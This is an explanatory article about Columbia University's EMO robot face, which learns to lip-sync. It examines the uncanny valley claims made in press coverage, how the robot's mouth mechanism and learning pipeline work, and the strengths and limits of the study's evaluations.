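# Uncanny valley reactions to Columbia University's lip-syncing robot EMO

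## The EMO robot and the idea of the uncanny valley

EMO is a robotic face that engineers at Columbia University in New York built to move its silicone lips in time with speech and song. They presented it on 14 January 2026, and much of the news coverage that followed focused on the "uncanny valley", the proposed drop in liking, felt as eeriness, when something looks or moves almost but not quite like a human. Reporters disagreed about whether EMO falls into that valley, and some gave both answers in one article. Live Science's *Creepy humanoid robot face learned to move its lips more accurately* says in its text that the robot avoids the valley, despite calling it creepy in the headline. In BGR's *A Humanoid Robot Learned Expressions From YouTube, And The Results Are Terrifying*, the reporter found the video unnerving but two paragraphs later credited the researchers' method with avoiding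 the valley.

Both articles are about the same robot and the same set of demonstrations. The contradiction between them is probably due in part to loose wording, since people use "uncanny valley" to mean both a creepy feeling and a particular curve on a graph. It may also be partly real, because a viewer can admire the robot's lip movements and still dislike its face.

### What Columbia presented

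EMO is a head with no body, so New Atlas put the word "robot" in quotation marks in *Lip-syncing robot watches your face to speak like you*. The article describes 26 tiny motors in the head, which move a soft silicone skin. EMO also has cameras in its eyeballs, a microphone and a speaker in its head, and a small computer in its base. According to Science News Explores' *Would lip-synching make androids seem less creepy?*, the team tints the skin slightly blue so that nobody can mistake the robot for a person.

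Yuhang Hu led the work as a doctoral student at Columbia's Creative Machines Lab, directed by Hod Lipson, a professor of mechanical engineering. The paper has thirteen other authors. The lab had already used the name EMO for a 2024 version of the face that anticipated people's smiles. The 2026 version talks and sings.

The journal *Science Robotics* received Hu, Lin and colleagues' *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots* (2026) on 7 March 2025, accepted it on 10 December and published it on 14 January 2026, with the robot on the cover. Columbia Engineering announced the paper the same day in *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026), the source of most of the quotations in later press coverage.

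Five short films accompany the paper. In one, the robot speaks phrases in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese, Hebrew and Arabic. In another, it sings a song that the team made with Suno, an AI music generator. Reuters, in *Columbia engineers teach robot to lip-sync by watching itself and humans* (2026), gave the song's title as "metalman". It is on the album "hello world_", whose web page, Creative Machines Lab's *hello world_*, credits the dozen AI-composed songs to the robot. In the lyrics on that page, a machine pleads to feel emotion and asks why nobody believes it. A viewer who finds this film creepy may be reacting to the words, the voice or the blue skin as much as to the lips.

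The research nevertheless focused on the lips. Lip sync is the match in shape and timing between visible lip movement and heard speech. Most talking robots do it badly, and Columbia Engineering compared the mouths of even the most advanced humanoids to a muppet's. A phoneme is a distinct speech sound, such as the "b" in "bat", and English has roughly 37 to 41 of them, depending on the dialect and how they are counted. A degree of freedom is one independent way a mechanism can move. A jaw that only opens and shuts has one degree of freedom, so it can move in time with a voice but can't purse the lips for a "w". EMO's mouth has ten, and the robot learned to use them from video, without hand-written rules for each phoneme.

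In the announcement, Lipson said the robot had particular difficulty with "B" and "W", and he expected it to improve with practice. Hu and colleagues, however, report in the paper that the robot closes its lips accurately on words such as "blue". They also argue that viewers quickly notice lips that stay slightly open on a "B" sound, and that this can cause discomfort or even the uncanny valley effect. If this argument is right, any remaining lapses on "B" are among the moments most likely to make viewers feel that something is wrong.

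### Mori's curve

Masahiro Mori (1927–2025), a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proposed the uncanny valley in 1970 in an essay for *Energy*, a magazine published by Esso's Japanese subsidiary. *The Uncanny Valley* (2012) is an English translation of the essay that Mori reviewed and authorised. He told the journalist Norri Kageki in *An Uncanny Mind* (2012) that it drew no response when it first appeared. No robots looked human at the time, so none could test the idea. Mori had disliked wax figures since childhood, and new electronic prosthetic hands gave him the same creepy sensation.

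His proposal is a graph with a thing's resemblance to a human being on the horizontal axis and people's affinity for it on the vertical axis. At first, affinity rises with likeness. An industrial robot arm, which has no face or legs, sits near the bottom left corner, and a toy robot with a head, two arms and two legs is halfway up the first peak. Beyond that peak, at a fairly high degree of likeness, the line plunges below zero, meaning that people feel something worse than indifference. It then climbs to a second, higher peak, where Mori placed the healthy human being. The uncanny valley is the dip between the two peaks.

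Mori placed a realistic prosthetic hand, with wrinkles, veins, fingernails and fingerprints, near the bottom of the valley. It looks real at a glance, but someone who shakes it feels a cold, boneless grip and loses any affinity for it. The hand is eerie because it first seemed to be flesh. EMO, a bluish head on a base, is unlikely to fool anyone in that way, and it does not obviously belong at the same point on the horizontal axis as the hand. Mori contrasted the hand with a puppet from *bunraku*, the traditional Japanese puppet theatre. The puppet is less realistic up close, but an audience sitting at a distance takes in the whole performance, including the movement of its hands and eyes, and can feel a great deal for the puppet.

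Mori drew a second curve for things that move, with higher peaks and a deeper valley than the curve for still things. People feel somewhat more affinity for an industrial robot when its gripper moves like a human hand, but a prosthetic hand that is already eerie gets worse when its fingers begin to close. Corpses are at the bottom of the valley for still things, and the living dead are at the bottom of the valley for moving things.

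One of Mori's examples closely resembles EMO. Engineers preparing for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka built a robot with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face so that it could smile. Its designer held that the speed of a smile was crucial, and when the same smile ran at half speed, it looked creepy instead of happy. This is an anecdote, not a measurement, but it is the best reason in Mori's essay to think that badly timed lip movements could make an otherwise acceptable face unsettling.

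Mori's advice to designers runs against the whole EMO project. He told them to aim for the first peak, with moderate likeness and considerable affinity, and not to attempt the second. The model he recommended was a wooden hand by a carver of Buddha statues, with jointed fingers, visible grain and no fingerprints. More than forty years later he gave Kageki the same advice and asked why anyone would risk going further. Lipson, by contrast, predicted in the announcement that humanoid robots will all have faces, and that unless their eyes and lips move properly they will "forever remain uncanny". That follows only if the faces are meant to look human. A robot with a cartoon face, or a face made of a few lines on a screen, could stay on Mori's first peak.

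Mori called the uncanny valley curve an intuition, and told Kageki that he had meant it more as advice to designers than as a scientific statement. *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, an experimental study of repeated encounters with robots, begins by pointing out that the idea was very widely used but had relatively little empirical proof behind it. The evidence has since grown. In *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, MacDorman (2025) cites a 2022 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, which found 354 papers with empirical work on the valley and a large average effect across 247 measured effects. MacDorman, who co-translated Mori's essay, adds that large-scale studies have reproduced the curve's characteristic shape. These findings give decent support to the claim that the dip exists, but they don't establish where a particular robot falls on the curve. Finding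 that out requires showing people the robot and asking them about it.

### Avoiding the valley, crossing it, and getting nearer

Writers have made at least four different claims about EMO and the uncanny valley, often treating them as interchangeable: that the robot avoids the valley, has crossed it, is close to crossing it, or is one step nearer to crossing it.

In Mori's scheme, a robot avoids the valley by staying on the near side of it, where it is plainly artificial but people still like it. Live Science instead reasoned that EMO avoids the valley because it moves its mouth exactly as a human does, which is an argument that EMO has crossed it. In Mori's sense, the claim needs a fairly simple test. Viewers would watch EMO and an obviously mechanical head say the same words, then rate both for eeriness, and EMO would have to be rated no eerier than the other head. Individual impressions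 are a poor substitute because they conflict. The Science News Explores reporter, who had found the lifelike robots Sophia and Ameca unsettling, did not feel that way watching EMO sing, but BGR's reporter was unnerved.

To say that EMO has crossed the uncanny valley is a much stronger claim. *Persistence of the uncanny valley* describes the theory that affinity recovers fully only when people can no longer tell a robot from a human, at which point they like it as much as they like a person. To support the claim, an experimenter would have to show viewers EMO and human speakers under the same conditions and find that they could not reliably tell them apart and liked them equally. EMO cannot pass this test because its makers coloured it so that people can tell it is not human. Lipson told Science News Explores that people should not come to mistake a machine for another human.

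EMO's blue skin does not rule out a weaker sense of "crossed", in which viewers know that EMO is a machine but judge it very humanlike and no eerier than a person. Even then, the experiment would have to include some less lifelike robots that score worse than EMO, and some plainly mechanical ones that score better than those. Otherwise there would be no evidence of a valley for EMO to have crossed. The closest thing to an outright claim that EMO has crossed it is a subheading, "Crossing the 'uncanny valley'", in Ticong's *Columbia's EMO Robot Learns Realistic Lip Sync* (2026), but the text below it does not go that far. Visual judgements are unstable here, even when experts make them. When Kageki asked Mori whether any robot had crossed the valley, Mori named HRP-4C, an adult-sized Japanese humanoid, but immediately added that it might still be a little eerie.

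Hu said in the announcement that "we are close to crossing" the valley. Supporting that claim would require ratings of EMO and of real people on the same scales, with only a small gap between them. A small gap in human likeness would not be enough, because Mori's curve is steep on the far side of the valley, and a robot that is only slightly less humanlike than a person can evoke much less affinity. A nearly human robot could therefore be almost across the valley or at the bottom of it. Mori compared the problem to carving a Buddha, where one last touch of the knife can ruin the statue.

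The paper's claim is more cautious than the announcement's. Hu and colleagues conclude that their robots are "still far from natural, yet one step closer to crossing the uncanny valley", and Lipson told The Debrief, in *This is the Missing Link in Robotics*, that EMO was far from perfect but on the path to crossing it. This claim is the easiest of the four to support. It would be enough to show that viewers judge the same head more human with the new lip control than with the old style.

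More realistic lip movements could bring a robot closer to crossing the uncanny valley and still make it eerier. This could happen if a head with a flapping jaw is not yet lifelike enough to be in the valley. If the head is already at the bottom, the same improvement would make it less eerie. Hu and colleagues write that more lifelike lip shapes "mitigate some of the risks" of the uncanny valley effect, which is right only in the second case. Telling the two cases apart would require asking viewers how eerie the face is. The study did not ask this of the 1,300 people who judged its videos, who instead chose the clip whose lip movements best matched a reference.

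## How the robot's mouth moves and how it learned to match speech

The lip movements those viewers judged depend on a mouth that can physically form the shapes of speech and software that picks the right shape at the right moment. An animated character needs only the software, because its lips are drawn and can take any shape instantly. A robot's motors need time to speed up and slow down, and its silicone skin resists their movement. Hu and colleagues warn that these limits make some facial movements difficult or even impossible.

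### The lip mechanism

The mouth has ten degrees of freedom, with four in the corners of the lips, three in the upper lip, two in the lower lip and one in the jaw. Each corner has two stacked motors, so it can pull back or push forward into a pucker. The upper and lower lips move up and down independently. The upper lip turns outward as it comes down, forming the pout people make for "w", "r" and "u". The lower lip tilts outward as it rises, on a joint that yields slightly against the soft skin.

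Many earlier robot faces move their skin with cables, which can pull a lip back but can't push it forward. This makes it harder to form the pursed lips that some sounds need. EMO instead uses linkages, which let its motors both push and pull the lips. The makers glued magnetic connectors to the skin, and these attach to four holders on the machinery underneath. The magnets also make the skin easy to remove. This helped during design because soft lips need constant small corrections before they form a convincing mouth, and on a cable-driven face the builders would have had to recalibrate the cables.

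Hu and colleagues designed the mechanism to cover 24 consonants and 16 vowels. Many of these sounds look alike on the lips. For example, "p", "b" and "m" all begin with a closed mouth. A mouth shape that several sounds share is called a "viseme", and the team sorted EMO's shapes into 12 visemes with the help of a chart that animators use. The robot bares its upper teeth for "h", "l" and "n", bites its lower lip for "f" and "v", and pouts for "w" and "r". The evidence for this coverage is a set of still pictures of the robot holding each pose, which show that the mouth can form the shapes but not whether it can form them on time in running speech.

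### From random movements to speech

Engineers usually make a robot's lips follow speech by designing a movement for each class of sound by hand, then playing the movements back in order and adjusting their speed to the sentence. Neighbouring sounds also change each other's mouth shape, an effect called coarticulation. For example, most people round their lips for the "oo" of "soon" while they are still saying the "s". Li, Huang and Li (2026) refined this approach in *Realistic Lip Motion Generation Based on 3D Dynamic Viseme and Coarticulation Modeling*, building a library of moving mouth shapes from the theory of Chinese pronunciation and adding an explicit model of coarticulation. Hu and colleagues wanted the robot to learn its movements from data instead.

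The team's method starts with motor babbling. The robot made random facial movements while a camera filmed it, and the team stored each frame with the motor command that produced it. The later stages used 20,000 of these pairs, which show how the face looks under a given command. To match speech, the robot needs the reverse, a command that will produce a given look. It also needs a target look to aim for.

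The target is a synthetic video. A text-to-speech program turns written words into audio, and a second program, Wav2Lip, makes EMO's face appear to speak them. *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (Prajwal, Namboodiri and colleagues, 2020) introduced Wav2Lip to redraw the mouth in existing footage to match a new soundtrack, for instance in a dubbed film. For each frame, the program takes a picture of the face, a copy with the lower half blanked out, and a short stretch of audio, and it fills in the missing half. During training, a separate network that could already detect mismatches between lips and sound checked the results five frames at a time, and Wav2Lip was penalized for each mismatch. Hu's team applied Wav2Lip to the babbling footage and obtained 5,173 frames in which EMO seems to talk, although its motors had never made those movements.

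To compare the synthetic pictures with the real ones, the team used a variational autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. An encoder compresses each picture into a latent vector of 16 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds an approximate picture from them. Training penalises differences between the original and the rebuilt picture. A second penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the latent vectors close to a standard bell-curve distribution, so that small changes in the numbers correspond to small changes in the picture. A latent vector can also preserve details that an outline of the lips would lose, such as whether the teeth are showing. An open mouth has much the same outline either way, but it suits an "f" with the teeth showing and an "a" without.

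The team first trained the autoencoder on the 20,000 real frames, then on real and synthetic frames together. In the second round, they also tried to keep the new latent vectors close to those from the first. Otherwise, the synthetic frames might have been encoded far from the real ones, and comparing the two would have been of little use.

Both kinds of picture were now in the same 16-dimensional space, so the computer could match each synthetic frame to the most similar real one. For a synthetic frame with latent vector L′, it calculated the straight-line distance ‖L′ − Lᵢ‖ to the latent vector Lᵢ of every real frame and picked the nearest. It then treated the motor command stored with that real frame as a command for speech. Random babbling is unlikely to contain many good speech shapes, so the team repeated the matching, adding some random noise for variety. Each round brought the movements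 closer to those of speech, and the team was satisfied after four. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 20,000 samples as distributed according to typical speech patterns, which suggests that the final training set came from these refined movements rather than the initial random ones.

If the robot spoke by playing back the nearest match for each frame, its lips would jump from one stored pose to another. To avoid this jitter, the team trained a transformer, a type of neural network that relates the items in a sequence to one another. It predicts the motor commands for the current and next frames from the last two motor commands and the latent vectors of the current and next target frames. The past commands indicate where the lips have just been, and the next frame's latent vector shows where they must go. The team trained the transformer on the 20,000 real frames, whose correct commands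 were known, and on the same frames played backwards, for a total of 40,000. When EMO speaks, the transformer uses latent vectors from the synthetic video instead of those from real frames.

The transformer receives no audio. Sound affects the lips only through the pictures that Wav2Lip draws, although Columbia's announcement describes the robot as translating audio directly into movement. Relying on pictures probably explains much of EMO's success with languages that were not in its training. The transformer does not have to learn any language, and Prajwal and colleagues had built Wav2Lip to work with any voice and tested it on synthetic speech in about five languages.

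### The penalty for open lips, and the word "mama"

A loss function is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. The transformer's loss has two parts. One is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the command the transformer predicts and the correct one:

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |A − Â|

Here A is the correct motor position, Â is the predicted position, and the sum runs over the N frames of a sequence. The other part is a closure loss, which Hu and colleagues added to make the lips meet fully on "b", "p" and "m":

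closure loss = k₀ Σ max(0, Â₀ − A₀) + k₁ Σ max(0, A₁ − Â₁) + k₂ Σ max(0, A₄ − Â₄)

The subscripts 0, 1 and 4 stand for the upper lip, the lower lip and the jaw, and the constants k₀, k₁ and k₂ set the weight of each. The total loss is the mean absolute error plus λ times the closure loss, where λ sets how much closure matters. Each term with "max" counts errors in one direction only. For example, the closure loss penalizes an upper lip that stays too high but not one that comes down too far, which adds only to the mean absolute error.

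"Mama" is among the paper's test words because the lips have to shut, open, shut and open again in a short time. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the text-to-speech program produces a 0.6-second recording, or 18 frames at 30 frames a second. The lips should be shut in frames 1 to 3 and 10 to 12, and open in the others. Wav2Lip generates 18 matching images of EMO's face. The encoder turns frame 10, where the second "m" begins, into a latent vector of 16 numbers, and frame 11 into a nearly identical one. The transformer takes both vectors and the commands for frames 8 and 9, when the mouth was open and the lower lip was at 0.30 and then 0.35 on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). It outputs 0.60 for frame 10 and 0.80 for frame 11, so the lip rises over two frames instead of snapping shut.

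During training, the loss penalized a gap between lips that should be closed more than it penalized pressing them together too hard. For example, the correct positions for a training frame with closed lips might be 0.20 for the upper lip, 0.80 for the lower lip and 0.90 for the jaw. If one version of the transformer predicts 0.25, 0.74 and 0.90, it leaves a gap between the lips. If another predicts 0.15, 0.86 and 0.90, it presses them together too hard. The mean absolute error over the three motors is about 0.037 in both cases. If the constants k are all 1 and λ is 0.5, the gap adds another 0.055, for a total loss of about 0.092, while pressing too hard adds nothing. The loss for the gap is therefore about two and a half times as large.

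The formula as printed applies the closure loss to every frame, including frames of open vowels. The transformer has no information about which sound is playing, so the penalty can't be limited to "m". This might make the mouth open slightly less than it should for other sounds, although Hu and colleagues do not report such an effect.

### Whether EMO learned from YouTube

Columbia Engineering's announcement gives a simpler account, in which EMO first learned to use its face by watching itself in a mirror, then learned to imitate human lips by watching hours of YouTube videos. The paper describes a front-facing camera instead of a mirror, but this makes little difference because either can supply a picture of the face. More significantly, neither the paper nor its supplement mentions YouTube or describes a stage in which the robot watched people.

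The announcement also calls the method a "vision-to-action" language model, abbreviated VLA. Roboticists normally use VLA for "vision-language-action" models, which produce movements from camera images and a verbal instruction. EMO's transformer turns pictures into motor commands, so "vision-to-action" is a reasonable description. But the transformer follows no verbal instructions, and the paper does not use the label.

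Interviews with Lipson do not settle the matter. Science News Explores reported that the robot watched YouTube videos, all in English, and then practised at the mirror, which reverses the university's order. The Debrief followed the university's order but quoted an email from Lipson saying that the robot's AI learns by watching people, then watching itself in the mirror, and comparing. This resembles the matching procedure in the paper, except that the paper uses synthetic videos of EMO's own face instead of people. A Creative Machines Lab web page gives both versions, stating that the robot learned "directly by observing humans" above an abstract that describes a self-supervised pipeline, meaning one that needs no human labels.

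Video of human lips enters the published pipeline only through Wav2Lip, a program that Prajwal and colleagues trained years before Columbia's team used it on EMO. The standard version learned solely from the training portion of a collection called LRS2, about 29 hours of BBC television. *Deep Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2018) describes how LRS2 was assembled with software that cut programmes into sentences and tracked the speakers' faces. A sister collection, LRS3, came from YouTube, and *Uncovering the Visual Contribution in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2024) lists more than 400 hours of TED and TEDx talks in it. Prajwal and colleagues used LRS3 only to test Wav2Lip, and they downloaded other YouTube clips for a second test.

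The study's public data fit the paper's account. Hu and colleagues deposited real images of the robot with the matching motor commands, plus synthetic videos of the robot speaking. They list no footage of people and state that the videos made for the evaluation contain no human recordings. This isn't conclusive, because copyright could have kept YouTube clips out of a public archive, and the team may have used such clips at a stage the paper leaves out.

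Another possibility is that the announcement mixed up two projects. Columbia Engineering said that the earlier version of Emo (2024), which anticipated smiles, learned by observing videos of human facial expressions frame by frame. No available source confirms that the YouTube story came from this. For the results published in January 2026, the paper's description is safer to rely on because it is far more detailed and agrees with the data. At least one news account, ScienceBlog's *Mirror Training*, followed the paper in describing the targets as synthetic videos of the robot's own face.

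If EMO's targets come from Wav2Lip, EMO will copy Wav2Lip's mistakes, and even a perfect copy would be only as convincing as the synthetic video. Prajwal and colleagues asked 14 people to rate how well the lips matched the sound on a five-point scale. Two versions of Wav2Lip scored 3.98 and 3.85 with text-to-speech audio, the kind EMO uses for its spoken sentences, while the original videos scored 4.83. Those ratings are for human faces, and nobody has published equivalent ratings for Wav2Lip on a blue silicone face.

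The published pipeline also has no way for EMO to learn from the people it meets, although Lipson promised in the announcement that the robot would improve the more it interacts with humans. Hu and colleagues mention such learning only as a hope for later robots.

### Where the motion still fails

Lipson's remark about "B" and "W" seems to contradict the paper's claim of accurate lip closures. The evidence for that claim is a film and a set of still images of single words that the team chose for testing. Hu and colleagues do not report how often the lips sealed or failed to seal. The robot may well close its lips cleanly on isolated words but miss some closures in full sentences, where it has less time, which would make both the remark and the claim true. In the human comparison, EMO's method had its largest lead on clips with many lip closures and rounded lips, so the simpler methods seem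 to have handled these sounds even worse.

The two faults might persist because of the loss function. The closure loss pushes the lips towards their position in the training data, so if Wav2Lip draws a "b" with the lips slightly apart, a transformer that works perfectly will reproduce the gap. "W" depends heavily on the corners of the mouth, which have to come forward to make the pucker. The closure loss covers only the upper lip, the lower lip and the jaw, so errors at the corners get no extra penalty.

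Timing is another weakness. Hu and colleagues write that people typically begin shaping their lips 80 to 300 milliseconds before they make a sound, and they propose a new module, trained on aligned audio, video and motor data, to reduce the remaining mismatch. Chandrasekaran, Trubanova and colleagues (2009), one of their sources, put the lead at 100 to 300 milliseconds in *The Natural Statistics of Audiovisual Speech*. Schwartz and Savariaux (2014) objected in *No, There Is No 150 ms Lead of Visual Speech* that a lead that long occurs only in isolated syllables or at the start of an utterance.

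Schwartz and Savariaux compared lips closing for a "p" after a silence to a hammer falling towards a table, because an onlooker sees both movements start well before hearing a sound. In the middle of speech, closing the lips also changes the sound, so the visible and audible events arrive almost together. The researchers recorded a French speaker saying eight syllables, including "pa", "ba" and "ma", both separately and in a continuous sequence. In the sequence, the sound ranged from 20 milliseconds ahead of the lips to 70 milliseconds behind them. For more complex speech, they expected a range from 40 milliseconds ahead to 200 milliseconds behind.

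Judging by these measurements, a robot that fails to prepare its lips should look worst at the beginning of a sentence and after a pause. In "mama", for example, the first "m" needs an early start if it follows a silence, while the second needs much less preparation. The transformer gets only one frame of notice, about 33 milliseconds, which is well short of 80. EMO may still prepare its lips to some extent, because Wav2Lip learned from footage of real speakers, who close their lips early, but Hu and colleagues don't measure how much. Viewers can notice an out-of-sync stretch of video only 50 to 100 milliseconds long, according to Prajwal and colleagues.

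The team also proposes more degrees of freedom, more training data, models that take in a longer stretch of speech, and a loss function that better reflects what people care about. The current loss measures errors in motor positions, but two errors of the same size can look very different on a face. These proposals all concern the mouth. A reporter for Science News Explores found the lips very lifelike but noticed that the head and eyes still moved a bit jerkily, which better lip sync alone would not fix.

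## What the laboratory measured, and what it did not

The Columbia team tested EMO's lip movements in two ways. A computer measured how closely the robot's mouth matched the synthetic video it was copying, and 1,300 online workers each picked the best of three videos of the robot. EMO's method won both tests by a wide margin. Both tests concerned the accuracy of the lip movements, and a viewer can find accurate movements creepy.

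### The machine score

The machine score, called the latent error, compares two pictures for each frame, the synthetic target and the real robot's mouth at the same moment. It is the mean squared difference between their 16-number latent vectors:

latent error = (1/16) Σ (L′ⱼ − Lⱼ)²

Here L′ⱼ is the jth number for the target, Lⱼ is the jth number for the real mouth, and the sum runs over all 16. The score for the whole recording is the average over its frames, and lower is better. If every one of the 16 numbers were off by 0.12, the latent error would be about 0.014.

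Hu and colleagues had ChatGPT write three short test passages, which they call sentences, and compared EMO's method with five alternatives. The landmark baseline picks the stored robot image whose lip outline is nearest to the target, and the loudness baseline opens the jaw according to how loud the audio is. Two more alternatives shift EMO's own movements out of time with the target, by 0.033 seconds (one video frame) or by half a second. The last one plays stored motor commands at random. These are the results for the first test sentence, which lasts 327 frames:

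| Method | Average latent error | Best frame | Worst frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO's method | 0.0140 | 0.0025 | 0.0539 |
| EMO's method, 0.033 s delay | 0.0494 | 0.0032 | 0.6567 |
| EMO's method, 0.5 s delay | 0.3606 | 0.0116 | 1.2822 |
| Landmark baseline | 0.4014 | 0.0109 | 1.4756 |
| Random movements | 0.5366 | 0.0298 | 2.7344 |
| Loudness baseline | 0.6265 | 0.1560 | 1.9580 |

The methods ranked in the same order on the other two sentences, where EMO's method averaged 0.0118 and 0.0136. In all three sentences, the loudness baseline's best frame was worse than the worst frame from EMO's method.

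More surprisingly, the loudness baseline did worse than random movements. Hu and colleagues explain that the baseline moves only the jaw, while random selection draws on 20,000 stored poses that resemble speech. The best frames fit this explanation. Random poses sometimes come close to the target by luck, but moving only the jaw always leaves some error because it can't round the lips or move the corners of the mouth.

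The delayed versions show that latent error is a poor guide to what a viewer would notice. A one-frame delay more than triples the error. *Perceptually Accurate 3D Talking Head Generation* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people noticed a mismatch only when speech ran more than 50 milliseconds ahead of the lips or more than 220 milliseconds behind them. By that standard, most viewers would miss a 33-millisecond delay in either direction. They would easily notice a half-second delay, yet the version with that delay has a lower latent error than the landmark baseline. Where the Columbia paper concludes that precise timing is crucial, it gives the shorter delay as 0.33 seconds, but this seems to be a misprint because the table and the description of the test both give 0.033.

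The design of the comparison also favours EMO's method, because its transformer works from the target's latent vector and the error is measured in the same kind of latent space. The landmark baseline is designed to match the outline of the lips and the loudness baseline to follow the volume of the voice, so neither is designed to reduce latent error. The result still shows that physical motors under silicone can reach the poses in the synthetic video, but it is weaker evidence that the movements look right to a person.

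Other research on talking faces gives reason for caution about scores that resemble the way a method was trained. In *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation*, Quignon, Chopin and colleagues (2025) collected 3,519 judgements of which of two videos looked more realistic, covering 17 face-animation programs. Two standard lip-sync scores, both calculated by a neural network called SyncNet, had no clear relationship to people's choices. Wav2Lip, which draws EMO's targets, had the best scores but was among the programs people chose least. Quignon and colleagues attribute this to its training, which used SyncNet to assess its output. People may also have marked Wav2Lip down for other reasons, since it redraws only the mouth and they were judging the realism of the whole video. But in *VoiceCraft-Dub* (2025), a study of automated dubbing in which people rated lip sync specifically,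 one of the same scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with their ratings.

An independent group has since reproduced the machine-measured result. In *ROSE*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt EMO's method and its baselines on their own 34-motor robot head and retrained the method on about 129,000 images of that head. Across two spoken clips and one sung clip, EMO's method did best, with average scores between 0.017 and 0.020, followed by the landmark baseline, random movements and the loudness baseline, the same order as at Columbia. The method's advantage is therefore not limited to EMO's face, though the replication used the same kind of score and has the same weakness.

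### Eleven languages, one sentence each

The team also calculated latent error for speech in English and ten other languages, to find out whether a robot trained mainly on English could handle unfamiliar sounds. They tested English with two voices, a female one and an older male one. The average error for each of the other languages fell within the error bars for the female English voice. Errors for Russian and Chinese varied slightly more than the rest, which Hu and colleagues attributed to those languages' more complex sounds.

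Each language had a single test sentence. The error bars show how much the error varied from frame to frame within that sentence, so they don't show how the robot would do on a second sentence in the same language. A language can also fall within the error bars easily. The first of the three ChatGPT sentences, for example, had an average error of 0.0140 and a standard deviation of 0.0091, so a language could have an average error 65% higher and still fall within one standard deviation.

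The target for each language was again a synthetic video. A low error in Arabic means the robot copied the synthetic mouth well, whether or not that mouth moved correctly for Arabic. An Arabic speaker could have judged this, but the team did not ask speakers of the ten languages to rate the clips. The test supports the narrower conclusion that the last stage of the system, which turns pictures into motor commands, still works when the pictures show speech in another language.

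### What the online workers did

The test with people used only English. Hu and colleagues cut recordings of the three ChatGPT sentences into 13 clips of two to seven seconds and recruited workers through a commercial Amazon service. Each of the 1,300 workers judged one clip, and each clip received 100 judgements.

Workers saw four videos at once. The top one was the reference, a computer-generated video of EMO's face with ideal lip motion. Below it were three recordings of the physical robot, one each for EMO's method, the loudness baseline and the landmark baseline. Each clip played five times in a row, and workers could replay it before choosing the robot video whose lip movements best matched the reference in quality and timing.

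The team used a reference because workers who judged the robot without one had interpreted the task in ambiguous or inconsistent ways. Robot faces differ from human faces in shape and appearance, and most of the workers were not experts. The reference gave all the workers the same standard and directed their attention to articulation and timing. Hu and colleagues did not consider this method perfect and suggest that later studies could use expert raters or ask for preferences without a reference.

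The researchers made the reference video with Heygem, an open-source lip-sync program, instead of Wav2Lip, which supplied EMO's targets. This was sensible, because otherwise workers would have compared the robot with the video it was copying. EMO's method may still have had some advantage, since it is the only one of the three designed to reproduce every detail of a synthetic talking face. How much this mattered depends on what workers were asked. The supplement's main text describes the task as matching the reference, but a screenshot caption describes it as choosing the lip sync "most accurate with the audio". Workers who followed the second instruction could have relied more on their own sense of how speech looks.

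Hu and colleagues filmed the robot from about 30 degrees to one side to make the depth of the lip and jaw movements easier to see. This angle also makes a pucker easier to see, which probably helped EMO's method when it was compared with a baseline that moves only the jaw. The advantage might be smaller from the front, which is how people usually see someone they are talking to.

### What they chose

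EMO's method received 812 of the 1,300 choices. If the workers had chosen at random, each method would have received about a third.

| Method | All workers | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO's method | 812 (62.46%) | 384 (54.62%) | 426 (71.60%) |
| Loudness baseline | 301 (23.15%) | 183 (26.03%) | 118 (19.83%) |
| Landmark baseline | 187 (14.38%) | 136 (19.35%) | 51 (8.57%) |
| Total | 1,300 | 703 | 595 |

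The first column includes two workers who gave their gender as "other", both of whom chose EMO's method.

A chi-square test measures how far counts like these depart from an even split. For each method, it takes the difference between the actual and expected counts, squares it and divides by the expected count, which here is 433.3:

χ² = (812 − 433.3)²/433.3 + (301 − 433.3)²/433.3 + (187 − 433.3)²/433.3 ≈ 511.3

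The paper's unrounded figure is 511.34. With three options, random choices would produce a value above 6 only about one time in 20, so chance can't explain this result. Each worker completed only one trial, which also makes the test more trustworthy because no one could vote for the same method repeatedly.

The test does not show that EMO's lips looked good, because workers had to pick one of the three videos. The 62.46% who picked EMO's method thought it was the closest match, but some of them may have thought all three were poor. The two methods it was compared with were also simple. A stronger test would have included a carefully hand-programmed mouth or another laboratory's learned method. Fu and colleagues ran such a comparison on their own robot head, and viewers rated EMO's method 3.40 out of 5 for lip sync and Fu's new method 3.78.

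Fu and colleagues also had people rate EMO's method by itself, which Columbia's study did not. On the head they used, the method scored 2.98 out of 5 for realism, almost exactly the middle of the scale. EMO's own face might score higher or lower. Fu and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

### Differences between clips

EMO's method came first on all 13 clips, with 54% to 72% of the choices. It did best on "My design is to assist and learn not to feel or be conscious". Hu and colleagues link the variation to the sounds in each clip. They report an average of 67.6% for five clips rich in lip closures and rounded lips, and 57.4% for five clips with more open vowels and hissing sounds such as "f". If they are right, the method helps most when speech requires precise lip shapes.

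The evidence for this pattern is weak. The first group is exactly the five clips on which EMO's method did best, and the second is the five on which it did worst. The team's descriptions of the sounds don't separate the groups either. Clips 4 and 5 have identical descriptions, listing lip closures, lip-to-teeth contacts and rounded vowels, but clip 4 is in the first group and clip 5 is in the second.

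Chance could account for most of the variation between clips. If viewers favoured EMO's method equally on every clip, with a true share of 62.5%, its measured share would still vary with a standard deviation of about 4.8 percentage points, because there were only 100 choices per clip. The actual standard deviation is 5.2 points. Under the same assumption, the gap between the top five and bottom five of the 13 clips would typically be about nine points, close to the ten that the team found.

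These results therefore can't show that EMO handles lip closures and rounding especially well, and they don't counter Lipson's remark about "B" and "W" in Columbia Engineering's announcement.

### Men, women and older people

Men chose EMO's method more often than women did, by 72% to 55%. The gap is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but Hu and colleagues do not discuss it.

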